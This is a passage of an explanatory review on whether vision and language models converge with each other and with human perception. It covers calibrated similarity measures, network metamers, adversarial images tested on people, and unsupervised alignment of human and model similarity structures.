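Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between the two sets of items, leaving each model's width, depth and arrangement of codes unchanged. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large pair scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25. The raw similarity score rises with model size, but the calibrated score falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20.

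The calibration procedure was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 pictures and captions from the original experiment. CKA correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For the Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of codes to fit the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far away those neighbours were.

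Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker because systems can agree on which items are neighbours without agreeing on the distances between them.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They treat a code as a weighted sum of the item's attributes, with weights that differ between models. A fox and a wolf are both furry, four-legged and wild, so they lie close together in any model that gives each of these attributes reasonable weight. How much closer the fox is to the wolf than to a cat depends on the weights. If this is right, a translation map may need to do little more than adjust the weights, at least for models with little noise in their codes.

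### How fine the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%, which is a fairly broad group. In a collection that small, two models may both match a picture of a car with the only other car. In a larger collection, the vision model may match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between the models can therefore fall even though each finds a closer match.

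Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours among a million items and then among 15 million. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but the two models rarely have any of these neighbours in common. The overlap remained much higher between models with the same kind of input, at 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When the comparison used the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap between vision and language was stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

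Captions may leave out most of what a picture shows, which could lower the agreement between vision and language models. One test of this used longer captions for ImageNet photographs, written by another AI model. Agreement rose with caption length, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models when measured by representational similarity analysis, which compares the ranking of all the distances, and 83–92% when measured by CKA, which a few broad directions of variation dominate. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

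Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that neighbour overlap falls at least partly because the test compares smaller differences as the set grows. With more items, each item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it. In sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs, each doubling reduced the overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between language models that differed only in their random initialisation. For unrelated representations, the overlap would halve with each doubling.

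These results seem compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion. The decline may not prove that the models share only broad categories, but agreement between a vision model and a language model falls much faster than agreement between two vision models. The figures for two vision models may be the better guide to translation between people and vision models, since both work from images. Neither study measured how neighbours in human representations change as the set of images grows.

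### Whether distances converge too

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that the Aristotelian argument changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and measures only which items are linked, while CKA is global and also measures how similar the items are. Either difference could therefore explain the loss of the CKA trend.

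You and colleagues compared models using a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. Two models can share links in this tree even if they disagree about the lengths. Agreement on links generally grew with the models' capability, both for neighbours and for the tree. When the lengths also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened at both scales. On this account, models converge on which items are related, whether nearby or across the whole collection, and much less on the distances between them.

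Much of the tree reflects local structure, however. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. The tree's other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but they have not been shown to match better in larger models.

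Shi and colleagues also challenged the calibration. It shuffles the captions repeatedly and takes the maximum score across layers each time, so the threshold depends on the layers with the highest null baseline, which may not be the layers that match best. If that baseline rises faster than the true score as models grow, calibration can remove or even reverse the trend.

The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families of language models, averaged over the vision models.

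| Language models | Before calibration | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The raw score grew faster than the highest baseline only in Pythia, which was also the only family where the trend survived. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

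The fixed-layer results are also fragile. Two of the model families had only three sizes, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. The direction of the trend can also depend on how researchers prepare the codes. When Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each code to the same length, the middle layers of BLOOMZ showed a trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled the codes without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. There is good evidence that neighbour agreement between vision and language models exceeds chance, but the claim that it grows with model size is less secure than it appears from the calibrated results alone.

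### From machines to people

None of these comparisons between pictures and captions includes a person's representation of an image. Huh and colleagues extend the hypothesis to brains mainly by analogy, arguing that brains and networks face similar tasks and both have to extract the structure of the same world. They also cite earlier studies in which networks resembled brains or human similarity judgments, and report one small comparison of their own. They arranged colours by how often the colours occur near one another in photographs, and the result roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception. Language models produced a similar layout from text.

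A more direct approach is to find what vision models have in common and test whether people share it. According to Mahner and colleagues, studies including Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) found that structure shared across networks matches responses in human visual cortex more closely than structure specific to one network. These studies did not explain what the shared structure contains.

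Mahner and colleagues measured how widely individual dimensions are shared across models. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each object in THINGS, and broke each model's representation into 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension by matching it with a counterpart in every other model and averaging the agreement, using shuffled images to correct for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated breakdowns of the same model typically agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were well short of universal.

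The shared dimensions were also easier for people to interpret. Raters looked at the images with the highest values on a dimension and said whether they had a meaning or an appearance in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped images by meaning, alone or together with appearance. On average, removing a shared dimension changed a model's pattern of similarities no more than removing a dimension peculiar to that model. A translation limited to the shared dimensions could therefore omit much of the structure of the model's representation.

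Models with higher universality better predicted both macaque brain recordings (a correlation of 0.74) and human odd-one-out judgments (0.76). Many other differences between models could contribute to those correlations, so comparing dimensions within each model is more informative. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted the macaque recordings better than the other half did. It also predicted 42% of human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

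The difference supports some convergence between people and machines, but 42% is still much closer to chance than to the roughly 68% agreement among people. Vision models can evidently share much with one another that they don't share with people. The scores may partly reflect the method, which used only half of the 50 dimensions and did not reweight them to fit human choices.

Another result suggests that human representations overlap with the structure that models share. Mahner and colleagues examined nine models that other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgments, and found that eight had become more universal, or closer to other models. There would be little reason to expect this if human similarity judgments were idiosyncratic.

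### The world or the photographs

If people and models share these dimensions, it may be because models are converging on the statistics of the pictures and captions people produce, rather than because both have discovered the structure of reality. People photograph things that interest them, usually from eye level and with the subject near the middle. They also choose which pictures to put online and what to say about them.

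The formal argument for the Platonic hypothesis cannot exclude this reading. Huh and colleagues consider an idealised world of separate events, in which every observation, whether a picture or a caption, identifies exactly one event. A contrastive learner, a simplified relative of SimCLR, has to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, and under some further conditions, its codes for observations $a$ and $b$ satisfy

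$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}+c$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product, $P(a)$ is the overall probability of $a$, $P(a\mid b)$ is its probability close to $b$, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Since pictures and captions record the same events, a model of either should end up with the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how far the two can agree.

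The probabilities in the formula are those of the training data. If candles were present in 1% of all scenes in the world and 5% of scenes with a cake, the logarithm would be $\log 5$, or about 1.6. But people mostly photograph cakes at birthdays, so candles might appear in 2% of all photographs and 50% of those with a cake, which would make the logarithm $\log 25$, or about 3.2. Two models trained on separate collections of such photographs would converge on 3.2, so their agreement would not be evidence of the true figure.

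Comparisons of training data somewhat support the idea that the photographs matter. Mahner and colleagues compared four networks that differed only in their training images. The one trained only on faces had a universality score of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Seven CLIP models trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores, but this would be expected under both readings, because all seven collections consist of pictures people chose to put online.

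Bangachev and colleagues found a related effect in text. Different models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, and their disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency. A word four times as common would have about half the disagreement due to noise. Errors normally shrink at this rate as a sample grows, which suggests that models agree best about whatever people mention most. The models could still be estimating a biased average rather than a true one, because a larger sample improves the estimate of either.

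The dimensions that models share are unlikely to be only a by-product of the training photographs, and the best evidence for this is the macaque recordings. Macaques do not acquire their vision from captions or millions of web photographs, yet the shared dimensions predict their brain activity better than the dimensions that models do not share. But the macaques were looking at THINGS pictures, which show objects that people have names for, so we cannot tell from them whether the same agreement would hold for a forest floor or a rock face. Mahner and colleagues repeated their comparison of models on photographs of objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles. The models kept much the same order of universality (a correlation of 0.81), but these pictures still showed everyday objects.

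The choice of models may also exaggerate convergence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often aim for human-like performance, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Mahner and colleagues note that their 162 models are skewed towards tasks people find useful.

A better test would train networks on images that nobody had selected, such as those from a camera that runs all day on an animal or a vehicle, and then compare those networks with existing models and with people on unfamiliar material. If the shared dimensions reappeared, a common stock of everyday photographs would be a less likely explanation for them. The answer matters most for pictures unlike those people usually take. If convergence does depend on everyday photographs, agreement about foxes and cakes gives little reason to expect agreement about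 tumour scans.

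## What machines treat as the same and people do not

Nearly all of these comparisons used photographs, and two systems can agree on every photograph while registering different things. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have almost the same brightness. Suppose one system registers only the left pixel of each neighbouring pair and another only the right. Their codes for ordinary pictures will be nearly identical, so any similarity score will be close to its maximum. But if an image shows a cat in the left pixels and a lorry in the right, the first system will register a cat and the second a lorry.

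Each of these systems has an invariance, a change to an image that leaves the system's code the same. The first system's code stays the same however we change the right-hand pixels. Invariances are a sharper test than agreement because if a machine gives the same code to two images that a person tells apart, no map can translate the machine's codes into the person's. Such pairs are rare among photographs, so researchers have to construct them, just as they can choose images to make two models disagree.

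### Making metamers for a network

Metamers are different images that a system encodes in the same way. The best-known examples come from colour vision, where two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks. They recorded the activations $A$ that a photograph produced at one stage of a network. They then gave the network an image of random noise, recorded its activations $A'$ at the same stage, and adjusted the noise in small steps to reduce

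$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

The network's weights stayed fixed, so only the image changed. After 24,000 steps, the image produced almost the same activations as the photograph. Every later stage depends only on these activations, so it also responds to the two images almost identically. The researchers kept an image as a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than those of random pairs matched each other, and the network gave both images the same label.

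Feather and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the metamers. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or knife. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. A metamer of a bear photograph only had to be recognisable as a bear. It did not have to look the same as the photograph, because people can notice details that don't matter for recognising a bear, and a network trained to recognise objects may reasonably ignore them.

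The researchers tested ten standard networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. People could recognise metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance at the last stages. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. People recognised almost 90% of unaltered photographs under similar conditions, so the short viewing time does not explain their low accuracy. Networks trained without labels, including SimCLR, gave similar results. So did networks trained to rely less on texture, which suggests that a preference for texture is not the cause.

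### What made the metamers more recognisable

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every network that Feather and colleagues tried it on. The method makes the small change to each training image that most misleads the network, then trains the network to give the original label anyway. Random changes of the same size did not have the same benefit. Smoothing the signal before reducing its resolution also helped, though mostly for metamers from intermediate stages. None of these methods made metamers from late stages as recognisable as photographs.

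However, resistance to attack does not seem to explain why the metamers are recognisable. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Scores on standard tests of how well a network predicts brain activity were not significantly related to recognisability either, so a network can do well on those tests and still treat a bear and noise as the same.

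Other networks usually failed to recognise the late metamers too. The metamers that people found easier were also easier for other networks, which suggests that many of the invariances are specific to one network and not necessary for recognising objects. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) followed this up by making images that were metamers for several networks at once. Groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, produced natural-looking and recognisable metamers even at late stages, but groups of transformers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another directly, did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced metamers that looked natural but were hard to recognise, so combining networks doesn't always remove their peculiarities.

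People may have peculiar invariances too. Nobody can make metamers for a person in the same way, because the method requires access to all the internal responses and the connections that produce them. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system doesn't need such invariances, since changes to training and architecture removed many of them from the networks. The invariances are therefore avoidable, but people may still have them. A later method, MAME, searches for metamers using feedback from human viewers, which may make people's invariances easier to study directly.

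The results suggest that translating from a network's late stages would be difficult. The network's codes for a photograph of a bear and its metamer differ slightly, so a map could exist in principle, but it would have to turn that tiny difference into the difference people see between a bear and noise. A map fitted only to photographs would probably return the code for a bear in both cases. The early stages do not have this problem, but a map from them would have to perform most of the visual processing itself.

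### How many images a network calls a cat

A metamer has to match the activations that one photograph produces. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a much larger set, all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class $c$:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an image and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for image $x$. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $D$ is 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they started from random noise, adjusted the image to raise the probability of a class such as "cat", and stopped when it passed 0.9.

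They measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the images vary substantially. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, it equals

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

One measure of dimension gives 3 for three directions with equal variance, but only about 1.2 for two directions with variances of 9 and 1. The other compares the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the chance that the second distance is more than $t$ times the first is $t^{-d}$. For $t=1.1$, this is 91% in one dimension and 15% in twenty, so nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. With a limited number of samples, this measure underestimates high dimensions.

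The table gives the participation ratios. For ImageNet the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8.

| Network and category | Values per image | Dimension of the network's set | Dimension of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Standard classifier, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
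| CLIP, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | none exist |

The neighbour measure gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network's sets and about 20 for the photographs. The samples from standard networks looked like noise. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network classifies exponentially many images as cats that people would not. They call this exponential misalignment.

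They use it to explain adversarial examples. A set that spreads in almost every direction comes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to turn a dog into a "cat". In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, part of the expected squared distance from a random image to the set is $(D-d)/6$. For CIFAR-10 this part is about 510 if the set has 10 dimensions, nearly the expected squared distance between two random images, but only 2 if it has 3,060. (The rest depends on the size of the ellipsoid.)

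If this explanation is right, networks with lower-dimensional sets should be harder to attack. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which was trained to reduce the dimension. Random images were also further from the lower-dimensional sets. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. One network resisted attacks on 71% of test images. Some samples from its lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer, and those classes had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80. In a network that resisted attacks on 43%, every class had a dimension above 1,300 and the samples were unrecognisable.

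Adversarial training could cause both the lower dimension and the robustness, so the correlation does not show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. Salvatore and colleagues judged the samples by eye, without a recognition experiment. Feather and colleagues ran recognition experiments and found no significant link between recognisability and robustness among adversarially trained networks.

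### Whether photographs stand in for the human category

People recognize cats in line drawings, silhouettes and photographs with some noise, and Feather and colleagues cite evidence that people cope better than networks with all three. The set of images that people would accept as cats is therefore larger than the set of cat photographs, and it includes some that a network would reject. Salvatore and colleagues neither tested people nor measured drawings or noisy photographs, so their paper does not answer this objection.

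Strictly speaking, the human category also has the full 3,072 dimensions. We can raise or lower any value in a photograph of a cat very slightly, and people will still see a cat. The participation ratio is low for photographs because it measures how far the images spread in each direction, not whether they can vary at all.

Noise alone would not raise the participation ratio much, however. Suppose we add independent noise of equal strength to every value in a set of photographs with a participation ratio of 10, and ignore the limits on pixel values. If the total variance of the noise is $r$ times that of the photographs, the new ratio is

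$$\frac{(1+r)^2}{\dfrac{1}{10}+\dfrac{2r+r^2}{3072}}$$

The ratio is 12 when the noise has a tenth of the photographs' variance, and 40 when the two variances are equal. The noise would need about four times the photographs' variance to reach the 250 of the most robust networks, and nearly 280 times to reach 3,060. The neighbour measure is more vulnerable, because even weak noise can dominate the distances between very similar images. Drawings would add more directions, but nobody has measured how many.

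The sampling method is a bigger problem for the comparison. Images made by altering noise only until the network is confident will keep much of the noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If the researchers had sampled real photographs that the network confidently labels as cats, they would presumably have found about 10 dimensions, as they did for the human side. So the difference between 3,060 and 10 dimensions partly reflects where the two samples came from.

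The mismatch is even greater with CLIP. An image counted as a bedroom only if its code had a similarity of at least 0.6 to the code for "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with short, general descriptions, and white noise reaches about 0.25. The threshold therefore excludes most of the photographs that CLIP would classify correctly. The random letters gave the same dimension as the real descriptions, which also suggests that the measure reflects CLIP's response to optimised noise more than anything about bedrooms.

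Still, a network that is over 90% confident that a patch of noise is a cat does not share the human category, whatever the dimension of either set. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced similar images by starting from photographs and making large, visible changes that kept the network's original label. On CIFAR-10, the pictures turned into coloured noise while the network stayed almost fully confident, and a second network classified only about 49% of them correctly. Adversarial training did not prevent this. Borji tested only five people, so the human evidence is limited.

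### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Some patterns that look meaningless at first make more sense once we know the network's label. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images made to fool networks and, in most of the experiments, asked them to guess the machine's label for each one. They mainly reported the percentage of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, published in eLife, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated the average agreement instead.

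| Images and choice | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Images like television static, choose one of eight | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
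| Altered handwritten digits | 11% | 16% | 89% |
| Photographs altered in one corner, two labels | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 50% | 60% | 83% |

The last column makes the agreement look stronger than it was. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who matched the machine on two images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that people guessing at random would score about 45% by this method. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

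The average was still five times what guessing would give, so people evidently saw something relevant. Dujmović and colleagues think people relied mostly on superficial features, such as a colour or a curve that fits many labels. To test this, they chose wrong labels for ten of the patterns that shared a visible feature with the pattern. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano could also be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Agreement fell from 50% with random wrong labels to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers used their own judgment to pick hard labels, so the result shows that agreement is fragile but not how often it would fail in general.

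When Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images to fool two networks, people agreed with the networks' labels no more often than chance, either overall or on any single image. People did no better at matching the labels of images that fooled many networks at once. Two networks picked at random gave such an image the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the wrong labels were plausible.

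Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between what something looks like and what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. The network has to choose one of its labels, so its answer can't show that difference. This makes its answers less bizarre, but its confidence is still bizarre. In Dujmović and colleagues' experiment, the network gave "volcano" a confidence of over 99% with all 1,000 labels available.

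### Small changes that also sway people

The fooling images are strange enough that people can reason about them. It would be more surprising if people responded to the subtle changes that make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023).

In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw a picture and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered each picture to push a group of networks towards the wrong label, changing each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 255. As a control, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but largely destroyed its effect on networks. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the original pattern than with the upside-down one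 (95% confidence interval). Large changes may hide useful parts of a picture, though, so this experiment can't show that people saw anything of the other class.

The later experiments removed the time limit and used smaller changes of 2 to 16 levels. In one of them, people saw two versions of a picture that showed neither a cat nor a truck, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Damage to the image would not explain a consistent preference for the version altered towards the object named in the question.

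People chose that version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than they would have by guessing. The preference was also 5 to 7 points when the alternative was a mirrored copy of the changes, and 3 to 5 points when the changes made a picture more or less like its own class. About 390 people took part in each experiment. The preference grew with the size of the changes and tended to be stronger for pictures that had a stronger effect on a network the researchers had not used to make them.

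With these images, unlike metamers, the network distinguishes versions that people seem to treat as the same. If people did treat them as the same, human codes could not be translated into machine codes. The experiments suggest that people register at least some of the changes, but that the changes have very little effect on their choices. The networks usually changed their label, while people's choices moved a few percentage points from an even split. Some of the non-robust features that networks use may therefore be present in human vision with a very low weight. A translation could in principle raise that weight, but it would also amplify the variation in people's responses.

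### Performance and competence

Firestone has argued that comparisons between people and machines should separate performance from competence, a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Someone who knows a language well may still stumble over a long sentence in a noisy room. A difference in performance is evidence of a difference in competence only if the conditions did not cause it.

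The human eye limits which image changes people can notice. Zhou and Firestone note that many changes like the one that made a network label a panda a gibbon are too small to alter any pixel on a computer screen, whereas the network receives the numbers directly. We therefore can't infer anything about people's concepts of pandas and gibbons from their failure to notice these changes. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight cannot be the main explanation for why people and networks respond differently, because other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people can see but ignore when they name the object.

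Researchers can make the comparison fairer by changing the conditions for either people or machines. In their first experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues placed a layer that imitates the blur of the human retina in front of the networks used to design the image changes. Zhou and Firestone gave people a fixed list of labels, as the networks have. Giving a network a "none of these" option would be a similar adjustment, and a CIFAR-10 classifier might then use it for some of the noise it now labels a cat. Forced choice cannot fully explain CLIP's responses, because "bedroom" only had to pass a threshold, not outscore other labels.

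The distinction between discarding information and leaving it out of an answer matters more for people than for the network, because the network's metamers match in its internal activations rather than its answers. If a late stage gives a bear and a patch of noise the same code, more labels or more time will not recover the difference from that stage. Feather and colleagues suggest that the human brain may store an object's pose and lighting separately from its identity rather than discard them. A person could then ignore the pose when naming a bear and still use it to judge which way the bear is facing. If so, some human invariances belong to the task of naming objects, and the underlying representation keeps information that is missing from people's answers.

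## Matching the two without being told which items correspond

All the comparisons so far started from a list of which human and machine codes came from the same photograph. In a harder test, the researcher works without that list, removes the names from both sets of codes, and keeps only the distances within each set. The researcher then tries to work out which machine code matches which human code, for example which one represents the fox. Success would mean that the distances alone are enough to identify the items.

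Researchers call this unsupervised alignment. It requires more than a high correlation between the two sets of distances. For example, a model that only distinguished animals from vehicles would place two animals close together and an animal and a lorry far apart. People do the same, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) would give a high score. But the model would put all animals at the same distance from one another, so its distances couldn't distinguish the dog from the horse, and any pairing of animals with animals would fit equally well. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, simulated pairs of structures, each with a correlation of about 0.7 between its two sets of distances. Unsupervised alignment matched the items almost perfectly in some pairs and no better than chance in others.

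### The four images again

People's robin, penguin, jet and glider from the earlier example can be paired with the machine's in 24 ways. To score a pairing, we subtract the corresponding machine distance from each of the six human distances, then add up the squared differences. The table shows this calculation for the true pairing and for one that swaps the penguin and the jet.

| Human pair | Human distance | Machine distance, true pairing | Squared difference | Machine distance, jet and penguin swapped | Squared difference |
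|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, penguin | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.3600 | 0.30 | 0.0100 |
| Robin, jet | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.2500 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Robin, glider | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.2500 | 0.20 | 0.2500 |
| Penguin, jet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Penguin, glider | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.0225 | 0.25 | 0.3600 |
| Jet, glider | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.1600 |
| Total | | | 0.885 | | 0.780 |

The best structural match, meaning the assignment with the smallest mismatch, gets two of the four items wrong because it swaps the penguin and the jet. The swap fits well because the machine's penguin is 0.80 from its robin and 0.90 from its jet, and people's jet is exactly those distances from their robin and penguin. Four more of the 24 possible assignments also have a smaller mismatch than the correct one, including one that gets every item wrong, with a mismatch of 0.815.

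### The objective and the search

Trying every assignment soon becomes impossible. With 93 items there are more than $10^{144}$. *Optimal transport for automatic alignment of untargeted metabolomic data*, which uses the same method to match chemical measurements, describes the usual way round this, which is to allow partial matches. The method then looks for the table of partial matches, $\Gamma$, that makes this cost as small as possible:

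$$S(\Gamma)=\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k,l}\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}\,\big(D^{Y}_{ij}-D^{X}_{kl}\big)^2$$

Here $D^{Y}_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ for people, and $D^{X}_{kl}$ is the distance between items $k$ and $l$ for the machine. The smallest possible value of $S(\Gamma)$ is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. The table $\Gamma$ holds the assignment, which Kawakita and colleagues compare to a plan for moving sand. Each of the $n$ human items starts with a pile of size $1/n$, each machine item must end with a pile of the same size, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the amount that goes from human item $i$ to machine item $k$. If most of the robin's sand goes to one machine item, that item is the robin's likely counterpart.

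Each term in the sum involves two moves. If $i$ goes to $k$ and $j$ goes to $l$, the distance between $i$ and $j$ should equal the distance between $k$ and $l$, and any difference adds to the sum. For a one-to-one assignment of our four images, the formula counts each pair twice and divides by 16. This gives 0.111 for the true pairing and 0.098 for the swap, so the swap still scores lower.

Partial matches make the search possible but not easy, because it can stop at a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves even though a better one exists. This can happen even with the four images. Suppose a search exchanges two items at a time and starts with the robin and the glider swapped, which gives a score of 0.805 (lower is better). All six possible exchanges raise the score, so the search stops there and never finds the assignment that scores 0.780.

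Researchers reduce this risk in two ways. They start many times from random plans, and they add a term that rewards spreading the sand:

$$\min_{\Gamma}\,\big[\,S(\Gamma)-\varepsilon\,H(\Gamma)\,\big]$$

The entropy $H(\Gamma)$ is large when each pile is divided among many destinations, and $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the entropy term. This term smooths the problem and makes good plans easier to find. The researchers run the optimization several hundred times with different values of $\varepsilon$ and keep the plan with the lowest cost, calculated without the entropy term. That plan is not guaranteed to be the best possible.

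The item labels are used only after the matching is done, to score it. The matching rate is the share of items for which the transport plan gives the most weight to the true counterpart. The method can then also produce a map for translating new items, by rotating one set of points until the matched items lie as close together as possible.

### Objects: what the correlation missed

Takahashi and colleagues applied this to the 1,854 THINGS objects and 27 models. They took human distances from an embedding of the odd-one-out judgments and machine distances from each model's last layer before its output. The table gives approximate results. A random pairing would match about one object, or 0.05%, and would get the category, such as "animal" or "tool", right about 15% of the time.

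| Training | RSA | Objects matched, best-fitting plan | Objects matched, best-matching plan | Categories matched, best-fitting plan | Categories matched, best-matching plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (pictures and captions) | 0.5 | 20% for some models | 10% or more for most | 50% for some models | over 40% for most |
| Labels, with or without earlier label-free training | 0.4 to 0.45 | 10% for some models | 10% for most | over 40% for some models | over 40% for most |
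| Contrastive, no labels | 0.4 | chance | 1.5% at most | chance | 25% |
| Masked images, no labels | 0.1 | chance | chance | chance | chance |

RSA scores are similar across the first three rows, except for one model that combined masked images with labels and scored only 0.25. The matching test shows clear differences between these rows. A CLIP model did best, matching 26.2% of the objects, and its mistakes tended to be objects with related meanings. A SimCLR network matched none, even though its correlation was about 0.4.

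The meaning of the figures depends on which plan they come from. The best-fitting plan is the one that fits the distances most closely, and a researcher can identify it without knowing the correct pairs. The best-matching plan is the one with the most correct pairs among the 500 runs, so identifying it requires the answers. Takahashi and colleagues report it because plans that fit almost equally well can have very different matching rates, so the result from the best-fitting plan in a limited search may be a matter of luck. That is a fair reason, but only the best-fitting plan shows how well items can be matched from structure alone. A best-matching plan with a high matching rate shows that at least one run ended near the correct pairing, while another plan fitted the distances better. Similarly, the true pairing of the four images fits tolerably, but a wrong pairing fits better.

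Many models trained with labels or captions did well only by the second standard, and most of them were close to chance at the best-fitting plan. Takahashi and colleagues single out three CLIP models for high scores. Two of these were trained on a smaller version of a dataset than another CLIP model with the same architecture, so more captions do not seem to guarantee a better match. Some models may also have failed because the search missed a better-fitting plan.

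The label-free models did somewhat better than "chance" suggests. The best of them matched 27 objects in its best-matching plan, whereas the best of 500 random pairings would typically match about five. When Takahashi and colleagues sorted each model's codes into clusters, the contrastive models' clusters agreed with human categories about as well as the label-trained models' clusters did. The contrastive models apparently grouped animals together and tools together, but the distances were not enough to identify which group was which.

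The study gives no human baseline for the 26.2%. Two objects such as a canoe and a kayak may have nearly the same distances to everything else, so a little noise in the human data could be enough to swap them. Matching one half of the human judgments to the other would show how much of the shortfall comes from such near-ties.

### Language on both sides

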